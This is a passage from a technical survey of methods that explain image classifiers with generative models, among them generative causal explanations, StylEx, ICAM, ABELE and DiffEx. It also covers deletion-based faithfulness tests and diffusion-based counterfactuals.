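Training needs a number for how strongly $\alpha$ influences $Y$. The average causal effect, a common choice, captures only changes in averages, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a measure called information flow:

$$I(\alpha\to Y)=\int p(\alpha)\sum_y p(y\mid do(\alpha))\,\log\frac{p(y\mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\,p(y\mid do(\alpha'))\,d\alpha'}\;d\alpha$$

The expression $do(\alpha)$ means setting $\alpha$ by hand, regardless of what would normally determine it. The fraction compares the outputs at one setting of $\alpha$ with the outputs averaged over all settings. If $\alpha$ has no influence, the two are equal, so the logarithm and the flow are both zero.

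Setting a value is not generally the same as observing it. Suppose $\alpha$ controlled haemorrhages, $\beta$ controlled the rim, and high values of the two tended to occur together. Observing a high $\alpha$ would make a high $\beta$ likely too, and the output might change only because of the rim. Setting $\alpha$ by hand would leave the rim as it was. In this model, however, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent draws from a normal distribution, and no arrow points into either. Observing $\alpha$ gives no information about $\beta$, so $p(y\mid do(\alpha))=p(y\mid\alpha)$. With this substitution, the information flow becomes ordinary mutual information:

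$$\mathcal{C}(\alpha,Y)=I(\alpha;Y)=H(Y)-\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[H(Y\mid\alpha)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier labels half of all generated images "diseased". The uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a positive $\alpha$ gives a diseased image 95% of the time and a negative one 5% of the time, knowing $\alpha$ reduces the uncertainty to 0.20 nats, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the difference, 0.49 nats. If $\alpha$ controls only brightness and the classifier ignores brightness, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

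The second term averages the classifier's outputs over $\beta$ before measuring their uncertainty. If $\beta$ influences the output, $Y$ therefore remains uncertain when $\alpha$ is known, which lowers $\mathcal{C}$. This pushes the information the classifier uses out of $\beta$, although no term in the objective directly measures $\beta$'s influence.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information in general measures correlation, and that it can be read as causal only under their modelling assumptions. VAE training encourages independent factors but doesn't guarantee them. A single factor may also change several image features at once, and the causal claim applies to the factor as a whole, not to each feature.

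#### The objective and the size of the code

The full objective adds a term that keeps the images realistic:

$$\max_g\;\; \mathcal{C}(\alpha,Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of the data, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without $\mathcal{D}$, the decoder could generate anything that changes the classifier's output, including adversarial noise.

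In the experiments with handwritten digits 3 and 8, each training step drew 100 values of $\alpha$ and combined each with 25 draws of $\beta$, producing 2,500 images. The classifier scored every image, and the average scores for each $\alpha$ were used to estimate $\mathcal{C}$. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the training signal passes back through it to the decoder, so the method needs the classifier's gradients as well as its probabilities.

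Users must also choose $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. The recommended procedure treats the problem as maximising influence while keeping the images good enough:

1. Start with no causal factors and train for $\mathcal{D}$ alone. Increase $L$ until the fit to the data stops improving.
2. Convert one factor from $\beta$ to $\alpha$, so that $K$ rises by one and $L$ falls by one. Raise $\lambda$ until the fit returns to roughly its value in step 1.
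3. Repeat step 2 until $\mathcal{C}$ stops rising, and keep the settings from just before that point.

A small example shows why $\lambda$ matters. The classifier answers "yes" only if two features are both high, and the generative model has two causal factors. When $\lambda$ is small, both factors learn the same diagonal direction, which raises the two features together and changes the output most. A larger $\lambda$ makes the factors learn different directions, because two identical factors cannot reproduce data that vary equally in every direction.

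#### What the linear case proves

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the objective finds the right answer in one simple setting. The data are $N$ uncorrelated, normally distributed features. The classifier is $p(Y=1\mid x)=\sigma(a^\top x)$, where the vector $a$ gives the weight of each feature and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution. The decoder is linear with a little noise of variance $\gamma$:

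$$g(\alpha,\beta)=w_\alpha\,\alpha+W_\beta\,\beta+\varepsilon$$

Suppose there is one causal factor, $\alpha$, and $N-1$ other factors, $\beta$. For any positive $\lambda$, the best solution has $w_\alpha$ parallel to $a$ and every column of $W_\beta$ perpendicular to $a$. Then $\alpha$ changes exactly the combination of features that the classifier uses, and $\beta$ changes the features only in ways that don't affect the classifier's output.

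The proof rests on one formula. By symmetry, half of the drawn points fall on each side of the boundary whatever the decoder does, so $H(Y)$ is constant and only the uncertainty that remains after $\alpha$ is known matters. For a given $\alpha$,

$$p(Y=1\mid\alpha)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\langle a,w_\alpha\rangle}{\sqrt{1+a^\top W_\beta W_\beta^\top a+\gamma\lVert a\rVert^2}}\right)$$

The classifier is most certain when the fraction is far from zero. The numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ points in the same direction as $a$, and the denominator is smallest when $\beta$ changes nothing that the classifier uses.

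Real features are correlated, and the same formula can then give a direction that also changes features the classifier ignores. If a decoder has to reproduce a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ exactly, the best causal direction becomes $\Sigma a$ instead of $a$. Suppose two features, haemorrhages and rim darkness, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the classifier uses only haemorrhages, so $a=(1,0)$. Then $\Sigma a=(1,\,0.8)$, and raising $\alpha$ by one unit adds one unit of haemorrhage and 0.8 units of rim darkness.

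A user who looks only at $\alpha$ will probably conclude that the rim matters. The user can correct this by also looking at the remaining factor, $\beta$, which in this example moves only the rim and leaves the output unchanged. With a correlation of 1, this check would be impossible, because no factor could move the rim alone and still match the data.

#### The image experiments

The first image experiment explains a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The selection procedure gave one causal factor, $\alpha$, and seven others, with $\lambda=0.05$. Changing $\alpha$ turned a 3 into an 8 and flipped the classifier's prediction, while the slant and thickness of the strokes stayed the same. Changing the other factors altered slant and thickness but not the prediction. For a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s, two causal factors were enough. As one of them increased, the left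 branch of a 4 gradually closed into the loop of a 9 while the stem stayed in place.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran a harder test on small pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, which the classifier sorted with 95.2% accuracy. The procedure chose two causal factors and four others. They encoded each picture, replaced one factor with a random value, decoded the result and ran the classifier again. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a causal factor, but hardly changed when they replaced one of the others. Since training selects the causal factors for their influence on the classifier, this result mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

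They also derive a guarantee from the final value of $\mathcal{C}$. With three classes, the uncertainty about the classifier's answer can't exceed $\ln 3$ (about 1.10 nats). $\mathcal{C}$ reached 1.03 nats after training, so at most 0.07 nats (0.10 bits) of uncertainty remained. With so little left, the chance of a wrong guess is at most half the number of bits, so someone who knew only $\alpha$ could predict the classifier's answer with less than 5% error. The guarantee covers only images that the decoder generates, so $\mathcal{C}$ can be close to its maximum even if the classifier also relies on something that the decoder leaves out.

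Causal factors can influence a classifier's output even when the decoder's images are unrealistic. In a decoder with only 8 filters per layer, instead of the usual 64, the causal factors still changed the output and the other factors did not, but the images looked little like the training images.

### StylEx

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, extend the idea to detailed photographs with a method called StylEx. Like O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, they say they want to explain what the classifier learned, not the true label. StylEx trains a large generator and then searches it for useful factors, whereas a generative causal explanation reserves a few factors for the classifier in advance.

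The generator is StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces. It starts from a list of numbers $w$, which it converts into a longer list of style coordinates that control the layers of the network. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for faces in which $w$ has 512 numbers and there are 9,088 style coordinates. A single coordinate often controls one recognisable property, such as eye size.

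#### Training with the classifier in the loop

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns without the classifier, so it may never draw the details that decide the class. StylEx makes three changes. It adds an encoder $E$, which finds the code of an existing photograph $x$. It gives the generator the classifier's output $C(x)$ along with that code, so the reconstruction is $x'=G(E(x),C(x))$. And it adds a classifier term to the loss:

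$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\mathcal{L}_{reg}+\mathcal{L}_{rec}+D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\big]$$

The first two terms are the usual GAN loss and a regulariser that StyleGAN2 already uses. The third penalizes differences between the photograph and its reconstruction, in both pixels and codes. The last measures how much the classifier's output differs between the two. If the generator omits the haemorrhages when reconstructing a diseased eye, the result may still look like a good retinal photograph, but the classifier's output changes and the last term rises.

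#### Searching the style coordinates

After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for coordinates that raise the classifier's score for a chosen class:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. In each image, move every style coordinate up and then down, and record how much the score for the chosen class changes.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions, and keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
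4. Remove the images whose score this coordinate raised by more than a threshold, and repeat the search on the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

Because step 4 removes images, later coordinates have to account for cases that the earlier ones left unexplained. The search takes a lot of computation, since one pass over 100 images with 9,088 coordinates requires about 1.8 million drawings.

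To explain the classification of a single photograph, a user can rank the coordinates by their effect on the classifier's output for that photograph alone. When no single change has much effect, StylEx can instead combine changes, adding the most influential coordinate at each step until the classification flips. For one diseased leaf, three changes had little effect individually, but together they made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

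#### Flip rates and user studies

Lang and colleagues tested whether changing up to ten coordinates could flip the classifier's decision on 1,000 random images per task. They compared StylEx with two versions that used a standard StyleGAN2. One chose coordinates with AttFind. The other used an earlier rule by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between classes.

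| Classifier | StylEx | Standard GAN, AttFind | Standard GAN, earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling of the central retina | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age, as perceived from a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender, as perceived from a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

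For faces, the search is nearly enough by itself, since the standard generator already draws glasses, beards and wrinkles. For retinas, the training is essential because the standard generator drew only healthy eyes, and no change to its coordinates could produce a diseased one. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was usually not enough to flip the classifier's decision, but changing forty flipped it for 94% of the images.

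The retinal result is good evidence that a generative model trained without the classifier can miss features the classifier uses. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the classifier term requires only that the classifier's output stay the same. The generator might achieve this with a faint adversarial pattern instead of a visible sign of disease.

The user studies offer some reassurance, because people can evidently see the changes these coordinates make, although an invisible pattern could accompany them. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two others showed the same attribute. They were right 96% of the time for gender, 98% for age, 93% for cats and dogs and 92% for leaves, compared with 50% for guessing. When other participants described the changes in their own words, all of them used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate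 of the age classifier. The studies did not include retinas, where the flip rate was highest, but Lang and colleagues report that the top retinal attributes matched known signs of disease.

StylEx also has an advantage over a class swap, which changes every class feature at once. If the rim and the haemorrhages depend on different coordinates, StylEx can change them separately and show which one affects the classifier's output. But if the generator has learned to draw them together, StylEx has the same difficulty separating them as the other methods.

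### ICAM and ICAM-reg

*ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) avoids the gap between classifier and code by making them parts of the same network. The method, designed for brain scans, uses an attribute code for what distinguishes the classes and a content code for the rest. A single classification layer predicts the class from the attribute code. The attribute code is therefore a step in the classifier's own computation, unlike the codes in class association embedding, StylEx and generative causal explanations.

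ICAM explains only its own predictions, so a hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it to use ICAM. The training signal also comes from the true labels, so the principle of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues applies only in the sense that the classifier's mistakes pass through the same code as its correct answers.

Several parts of the training divide the information between the codes. The classification loss pushes class features into the attribute code. A content discriminator is trained to predict the class from the content code, and the content encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Class association embedding has no such discriminator and relies on its swaps instead. As in a VAE, another term pulls the attribute codes towards a normal distribution, which may be why Xie and colleagues saw little structure in ICAM-reg's codes.

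With this distribution, ICAM can explain a scan without a reference image. It draws random attribute codes until the classification layer assigns one to the opposite class, a step called rejection sampling. The decoder combines that code with the scan's content code, and subtracting the original scan from the result gives a saliency map. Repeating the procedure gives an average map and a map of how much the changes vary. For ageing brains, the changes varied most in the fluid-filled ventricles and the cortex.

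Bass and colleagues arrange the attribute code as a grid, with 8 × 10 = 80 numbers for two-dimensional images and 8 × 10 × 8 = 640 for three-dimensional scans. Their early versions used a plain list, which could not hold enough class information, and some of it ended up in the content code. Class association embedding uses only eight numbers, to exclude irrelevant information. The two designs suggest that a code can be too small as well as too large, though they are hard to compare directly because their images and architectures differ.

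*ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) adds a second layer that predicts a continuous quantity from the attribute code. On brain scans of people aged 45 to 80, it predicted age with an average error of 2.20 years. The method can also show why two people of the same age get different predictions. For example, the model estimated the ages of two 47-year-olds as 49 and 56. Translating between their scans showed larger ventricles and a thinner cortex in the person estimated to be 56.

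For older subjects, the average size of the changes in a map correlated slightly more with predicted age (0.306) than with true age (0.255). This would be expected if the maps reflect the model's predictions rather than true age, but the difference is small. A separately trained classifier also usually classified translated scans as having changed class.

### ABELE

StylEx and generative causal explanations need gradients, so they cannot explain many classifiers that are not neural networks. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) introduced ABELE in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. ABELE needs only the classifier's predictions, so it can explain a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the class.

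The generative model is an adversarial autoencoder. Its discriminator compares codes instead of images, and the encoder learns to produce codes that look like random draws from a chosen distribution. The codes have 4 numbers for handwritten digits, 8 for clothing and 16 for small colour photographs. This training uses neither labels nor the target classifier, so the code isn't divided into a class part and an individual part.

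ABELE uses the classifier when a user asks about a particular image. It encodes the image and generates many nearby codes, using a genetic algorithm to find some that keep the class and some that change it. The discriminator rejects codes unlike those of real images, which helps avoid empty regions in the latent space. The decoder turns the remaining codes into images, and the classifier labels those images. ABELE then fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes.

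The branch of the tree that contains the original image gives a rule for its class, and the closest branches that lead to other classes give counter-rules. Users can't interpret a rule such as "the third number exceeds 0.7", so ABELE generates new images that satisfy each rule. For a handwritten 9, the classifier still classified the image as a 9 when the loop was more compact, but as a 4 when the loop had a gap at the top and as a 7 when the lower part was too thin. ABELE also produces a saliency map from the median difference between the original and the generated images of the same class. Unlike most saliency maps, it shows which areas can vary without changing the classification.

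ABELE is similar to LIME but uses decoded images instead of greyed-out patches and a tree instead of a linear model. Guidotti and colleagues compared how often each simple model agreed with the classifier on its neighbourhood of altered images. ABELE's tree agreed more often for random forests on all three data sets, while LIME was slightly better for neural networks. ABELE's scores varied less from image to image.

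These scores cover only the images the autoencoder produced, which were rough. On colour photographs outside its training set, the typical error was about 45 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, compared with 20 on its training photographs. Guidotti and colleagues did not test the explanations on people and proposed medical images as a next step.

### From unnamed coordinates to named attributes

All these methods require people to look at the images and decide what a number in the code means. Li and colleagues instead assign meanings to directions in StyleGAN2's code beforehand. They use programs that locate the parts of a face to find directions that change one part, such as the mouth, and keep only those that leave the rest of the picture unchanged. They then compute the gradient of the classifier's score and restrict it to these directions. The resulting counterfactual image shows how changing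 only the mouth would affect the classifier's output.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduces DiffEx, a method that uses words instead of the coordinates of a learned code. DiffEx requires no training because it combines existing models. It appeared at a computer vision conference in 2025.

A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, first looks at a few sample images and writes a hierarchical list of attributes. For birds, "head" leads to "crest presence", which leads to "with a crest" and "without a crest". An editing tool based on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL then applies an attribute to each of $N$ images. In the conference version, Kazimi and colleagues define the influence of an attribute $s$ on class $y$ as

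$$I(s)=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}C(g(x_i,s),y)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}C(x_i,y)\right|$$

where $g(x_i,s)$ is the edited image and $C$ the classifier's score. Because the formula averages before it takes the absolute value, an attribute that raises the score of some images and lowers that of others can appear unimportant.

Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx uses beam search. It first scores broad groups of attributes, keeps the few with the most influence on the classifier, and expands only those into more specific attributes. A new combination stays in the search only if it has more influence than the one it came from. For a classifier of perceived age, a small pointed "Balbo" beard shifted the prediction towards older more than a full beard did. Changing lip colour or eye makeup alone had little effect, but changing both shifted the prediction strongly towards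 younger. Adding a collar made an animal classifier more likely to predict "dog", probably because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures.

In one study, 35 participants saw edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But the DiffEx participants also saw the name of the attribute, while the StylEx participants saw only the edited picture. The result shows that labels help people identify edits, but not whether the classifier uses the attributes.

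The main risk is an incomplete list. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may omit important attributes, especially in specialised fields. DiffEx cannot test an attribute that has no name, whereas a learned code can pick up a feature that nobody thought of. The edits may also change unrelated features. Fifty other participants gave them an average of about 3.2 out of 5 for leaving such features alone. The retinal list also includes "glaucoma" and "cataract", which are diagnoses rather than visible features. For these, a large change in the score does not show which part of the edit the classifier responded to.

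The table compares the six approaches. "Gradients" refers to those of the classifier under explanation.

| Method | What the code contains | Size of the code | Where the classifier enters training | Gradients needed? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class association embedding | Class features, with a separate individual code | 8 numbers, plus 1,048,576 | Normally nowhere; it can replace the discriminator's class head | Only if it replaces the class head | Series of images along a path, saliency map, map of all codes |
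| Generative causal explanations | Factors that move the output, and factors that should not | 1 + 7 for two digits; 2 + 4 for clothing | In the objective, through its outputs | Yes | Images that change as one factor varies |
| StylEx | Style coordinates, from which a search selects the influential ones | 9,088 in a standard face model | As an input to the generator and in the loss | Yes, in training; the search needs only outputs | Images with one or a few attributes changed |
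| ICAM and ICAM-reg | Class attributes, with a separate content code | 80 (flat images) or 640 (3D scans), plus the content code | It is part of the model and learns from true labels | Yes, in joint training | Translated scan, average and variance maps |
| ABELE | General image features, undivided | 4, 8 or 16 | Nowhere; it labels decoded images afterwards | No | Examples and counterexamples, saliency map |
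| DiffEx | Named attributes in place of a learned code | As long as the list | Nowhere; it scores edited images | No | Ranked list of attributes with edited images |

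## Are the explanations better than saliency maps and direct image edits?

Xie and colleagues compared class association embedding with nine other methods on all five of their image datasets. They compared saliency maps because nearly every explanation method can produce them. All but one of the methods explained the same ResNet-50 classifiers.

Of the nine competing methods, only LIME works by covering patches of the image. Five use a network's internal values: Grad-CAM, FullGrad (which combines gradients from all layers), its Simple and Smooth variants, and TS-CAM. TS-CAM uses the attention maps of a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and weighs them against one another. The other three, StylEx, ICAM-reg and LAGAN, generate altered images. LAGAN masks the areas that matter most and needs approximate lesion outlines for training.

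### How a deletion test scores a map

The test sorts the pixels of an image by their saliency scores and covers them in that order. Each covering places a square of 7 by 7 random values over the next pixel. After every step the classifier runs again, and the test records how far the probability of the true class has fallen. If $F_c(X_{i,p})$ is that probability for image $i$ with $p$ squares in place, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the fall over $K$ images and $N$ steps:

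$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[F_c(X_{i,0})-F_c(X_{i,p})\big]$$

Peak degradation (PD) is the largest average fall at any single step:

$$\mathrm{PD}=\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[F_c(X_{i,0})-F_c(X_{i,p})\big]$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two maps of one diseased eye highlight the same four spots but rank them in opposite orders.

| Squares placed | Probability, map A | Fall | Probability, map B | Fall |
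|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | | 0.90 | |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Map A has an AOPC of (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 4, or 0.46, and a peak degradation of 0.60. Map B has an AOPC of 0.23 and a peak degradation of 0.55. AOPC is higher when a map ranks the important spots first, while peak degradation mostly depends on whether the map highlights them at all.

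### The scores and the costs

Class association embedding had the highest AOPC in every collection.

| Method | Retina (OCT) | Brain scans 1 | Brain scans 2 | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class association embedding | 0.571 | 0.116 | 0.605 | 0.917 | 0.293 |
| LAGAN | 0.500 | 0.105 | 0.578 | 0.912 | 0.274 |
| ICAM-reg | 0.490 | 0.098 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.222 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.046 | 0.387 | 0.695 | 0.261 |
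| StylEx | 0.313 | 0.071 | 0.584 | 0.818 | 0.089 |
| TS-CAM | 0.337 | 0.070 | 0.504 | 0.767 | 0.145 |
| FullGrad | 0.307 | 0.092 | 0.446 | 0.767 | 0.124 |
| Simple FullGrad | 0.302 | 0.090 | 0.466 | 0.782 | 0.127 |
| Smooth FullGrad | 0.314 | 0.079 | 0.302 | 0.669 | 0.139 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.365 | 0.014 | 0.267 | 0.485 | 0.101 |

Class association embedding beat Grad-CAM by a large margin in every collection. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.058 on the retinal scans, where LIME came second, to 0.005 on the chest X-rays, where LAGAN did. It also had the highest peak degradation in every collection, by between 0.003 and 0.029. On the retinal scans it reached 0.708 against LIME's 0.682, and on the faces 0.422 against ICAM-reg's 0.419.

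Xie and colleagues note that every competing method had a poor AOPC in at least two collections, and they attribute this to the local traps described earlier. This explanation fits LIME's results, which were second best on the retinal scans but second to last on the first set of brain scans. It fits LAGAN's less well, because LAGAN has no map of the codes to guide it around traps, yet it came second or third in all five collections and was never more than 0.071 behind the best score.

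Once trained, class association embedding took 25 milliseconds on one graphics card to produce a map of a brain scan, compared with 27 for TS-CAM, 28 for LAGAN, 114 for Grad-CAM, 18.9 seconds for LIME and almost four minutes for StylEx. But Grad-CAM and LIME need no training, whereas class association embedding took between 2.6 hours on the smaller set of brain scans and 18.7 hours on the faces. At these speeds, the time saved on each map would make up for the 2.6 hours after about 500 maps compared with LIME, and after about 105,000 compared with Grad-CAM. Among the methods that train a generative model, class association embedding needed the least training time on every collection. For the faces, LAGAN needed 109 hours.

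### Problems with the comparison

The table of scores has no error bars, so nobody can tell whether a lead of 0.005 would hold with a different random selection of test images or a second training run. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports a fuller test, which compares BiCAM, a method for vision transformers, with three others by removing all 196 patches of each image one at a time. The test removes the most important patches first, then repeats the process with the least important first. The scores are averages over five random seeds, and significance tests support the ranking. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, BiCAM had the best combined score, 0.382 against 0.369 for the runner-up, AGCAM. AGCAM would have come out slightly ahead if the test had only removed the most important patches first, as Xie and colleagues did.

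TS-CAM cannot explain an outside classifier, so it uses its own transformer, and its score depends on how easily covered pixels disturb that transformer as well as on how good its maps are. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports how large this effect can be. A small transformer explained by its own attention had less than half the deletion score (lower is better) of two families of convolutional networks explained by Grad-CAM. The transformer's accuracy was close to chance after 40% of the pixels were removed, while the other networks' accuracy declined gradually. The audit's follow-up tests suggest that access to the transformer's attention accounts for part of the gap, but the comparison changes the network and the explanation together, so it can't fully separate their effects.

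StylEx shows a person one changed attribute at a time. It was not designed to produce saliency maps, and the only way to get one is to subtract one picture from another. Its AOPC on faces was the lowest of all ten methods, even though it had worked well on faces in the tests by Lang and colleagues. The low score is weak evidence of how well StylEx explains a classifier.

Another problem is that the scoring rule tracks the probability of the true class, not of the class the classifier chose. If the classifier labels a diseased eye "normal", the probability of disease starts low and has little room to fall. Maps of wrong decisions therefore barely affect the result, although a clinic would probably want those decisions explained first.

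The squares around two neighbouring pixels also mostly overlap, so adding the second square covers only 7 new pixels, while adding a distant one covers 49. Unless the procedure skips pixels that already lie under a square, a map with scattered peaks leads to more of the image being covered in the same number of steps, and may score higher for that reason alone.

Finally, the comparison has no baseline map with randomly ordered pixels. On the chest X-rays, even Grad-CAM, the weakest method there, reached a peak degradation of 0.769. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether all ten methods find the signs of pneumonia or random squares disrupt this classifier wherever they are placed. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu et al., 2024) found that existing measures of this type are poor at distinguishing advanced explanation methods from random scores. It proposes comparing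 groups of pixels in pairs to check whether the group with the higher saliency also has the greater effect on the output.

### What a deletion score can show about faithfulness

Random squares have the same problem that Munroe and colleagues raised about greyed-out patches. The classifier's output may fall only because the image looks unnatural. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) instead proposes using a generative model to fill the region with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels.

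An experiment in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) shows that covering part of an image can itself make classifiers fail. One network learned to draw masks that lower a particular classifier's confidence, and most classifiers then failed on the masked photographs. Filling the holes by inpainting, which continues the surrounding picture into the gap, raised accuracy dramatically, because the masks had left many of the relevant pixels in view. A deletion test would have scored those masks highly for locating the object, even though their disruptive shape caused most of the failures.

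Other measures of faithfulness don't settle the matter, because they give conflicting results. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies ten of them to the same explanations. For one ImageNet classifier, LIME and Grad-CAM tied with an average rank of 6.6, but their scores on individual measures were far apart. LIME must therefore have done better on some measures and Grad-CAM on others, so a researcher who used only one measure could have reported either method as more faithful. For another ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM had the better average rank, 7.0 against 8.5 for LIME.

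*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces Ra-NEM, a method that optimises the score directly, using a map's deletion and insertion curves together. The insertion curve records how the output recovers as pixels are restored. This is reasonable if one wants to know what the curves measure, but a high score on them is then no longer independent evidence that the map is right.

Deletion tests still have an advantage for judging a generative explainer: they alter the original photograph and do not involve the decoder. In the earlier example of the camera's dark rim, if the map highlights the rim but the classifier ignores it, covering the rim uses up steps without lowering the probability, so the AOPC drops. The test therefore penalises some of the errors that a class swap can hide. It is relevant to the second strength of faithfulness, whether the explanation identifies the features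 that cause the output.

Covering the regions a map highlights tests the map only roughly. If the classifier relies on the rim and the haemorrhages, and either one is enough for a diagnosis, covering one changes nothing, so a correct map looks wrong until both are covered. The test also scores the map rather than the class-associated code. Because the map's weights come from the target classifier's probabilities, a map could do well even if the code described the training data and not the classifier. Randomisation tests, which scramble the classifier's weights, are a more direct control.

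An alternative is to compare maps with hand-drawn outlines. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (2023) does this with photographs of cracked concrete. A generator changed each photograph into a counterfactual, and the difference between the two served as the map. Its overlap with the true cracks was only 12% lower than that of the best networks trained on outlined cracks, though the generator was trained without outlines. Grad-CAM did far worse, which supports the claim that a changed image locates fine detail better than Grad-CAM's coarse grid does. But a crack detector might rely on something other than the crack, in which case a map that matched the outline would be unfaithful.

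### Later results on ImageNet

Few independent comparisons include class association embedding. Wizwand, an online index of benchmark results, ranks 22 methods by AOPC on ImageNet under *explanation faithfulness*. It lists the method of Xie and colleagues at 0.601, compared with 0.806 for SVO, the best entry, and 0.676 for the explainer by Covert, Kim and Lee (2022). That explainer trains a second network to estimate Shapley values, which measure each patch's average contribution over all combinations of the other patches.

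If these figures are right, the advantage that Xie and colleagues found on medical images and faces does not extend to everyday photographs. But these figures deserve limited weight, because Wizwand doesn't state which classifier the methods explained or how the test covered the pixels. It is also unclear how class association embedding handled ImageNet's 1,000 classes, since a code of eight numbers may be too short for that many.

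The 0.601 also can't be compared with the 0.571 from the retinal scans, because AOPC depends on the classifier, the values that replace removed pixels, the number of steps and the class whose probability is tracked. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024), for instance, removes pixels in steps of 5% until none are left and tracks the probability of the class that the classifier predicted. Even with a fixed procedure, the highest score that any map could reach varies by classifier and image. No method exceeded 0.116 on the first set of brain scans, and without knowing the highest possible score, we can't tell whether that is poor or nearly perfect.

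Wizwand also ranks the methods by how well their maps separate the object in a photograph from its background. Class association embedding classifies 61.87% of the pixels correctly, compared with 77.47% for the method of Covert and colleagues. This ranking matters less for faithfulness. Somani (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that such maps should show the basis of a decision, which need not be the whole object. For example, if a classifier recognises zebras by a few stripes, a faithful map will highlight only those stripes.

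### What each kind of explanation can express

All these scores are based on an explanation's ranking of pixels, but a map can only show where something is, and often it does not even show what distinguishes one class from another. Saliency maps tend to highlight the same regions whichever class is being explained. *CASE* (2025) reduces this overlap by comparing the network's activations for the predicted class with those for a contrasting class. *DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) is closer to class association embedding because it contrasts an image with a chosen group of reference images. If that group is a whole class, the map shows where the image differs from the class, but not how.

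A changed image shows what the difference is. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (Carlyn, 2026) gives ImageNet examples in which a zebra gains brown colouring, a cheetah loses the spots behind its mouth, and an Egyptian cat loses its spots and becomes fluffy. This approach would also work for the sepia-toned pictures on which LIME failed, since a counterfactual image could have normal colours. However, the viewer has to notice the change and decide which part of it matters.

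Class-associated codes also make it easier to relate cases to each other, a benefit that deletion tests don't measure. A doctor with a saliency map and a counterfactual image for each of two patients can compare them visually, but neither explanation indicates whether the two eyes are diseased in the same way. The codes place every scan in a shared space, so one can measure the distance between two patients, look for subtypes within a disease, or transfer one patient's code to another's scan and see whether the same lesion appears.

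### Editing the image directly with diffusion models

Counterfactual images can also be made without a code. Several recent methods use the target classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model trained without class labels. The classifier's gradients determine what changes in the image, while the diffusion model keeps the result realistic.

#### DiME

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, the first of these methods. DiME adds noise to an image up to an intermediate level, then removes it in small steps. At each step, it uses the gradient of a loss with three terms to adjust the image. The first term is low when the classifier assigns the image to the new class. The other two penalise differences from the original, one in the pixels and the other in the features of a neural network.

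DiME can use an existing diffusion model without retraining it, but it is slow. The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradients mean little on noisy ones. As *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) explains, DiME therefore runs a second, complete denoising process at every step to give the classifier a clean image. With the usual starting point of 60 steps from the end, this takes about 1,800 passes through the diffusion network. If the class has not flipped by then, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier term of the loss.

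#### MaskDiME

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, replace the inner process with a single estimate, as the 2023 method, FastDiME, had done. A noisy picture is a weighted sum of a clean picture and noise, and the diffusion network predicts the noise, so one can solve for the clean picture:

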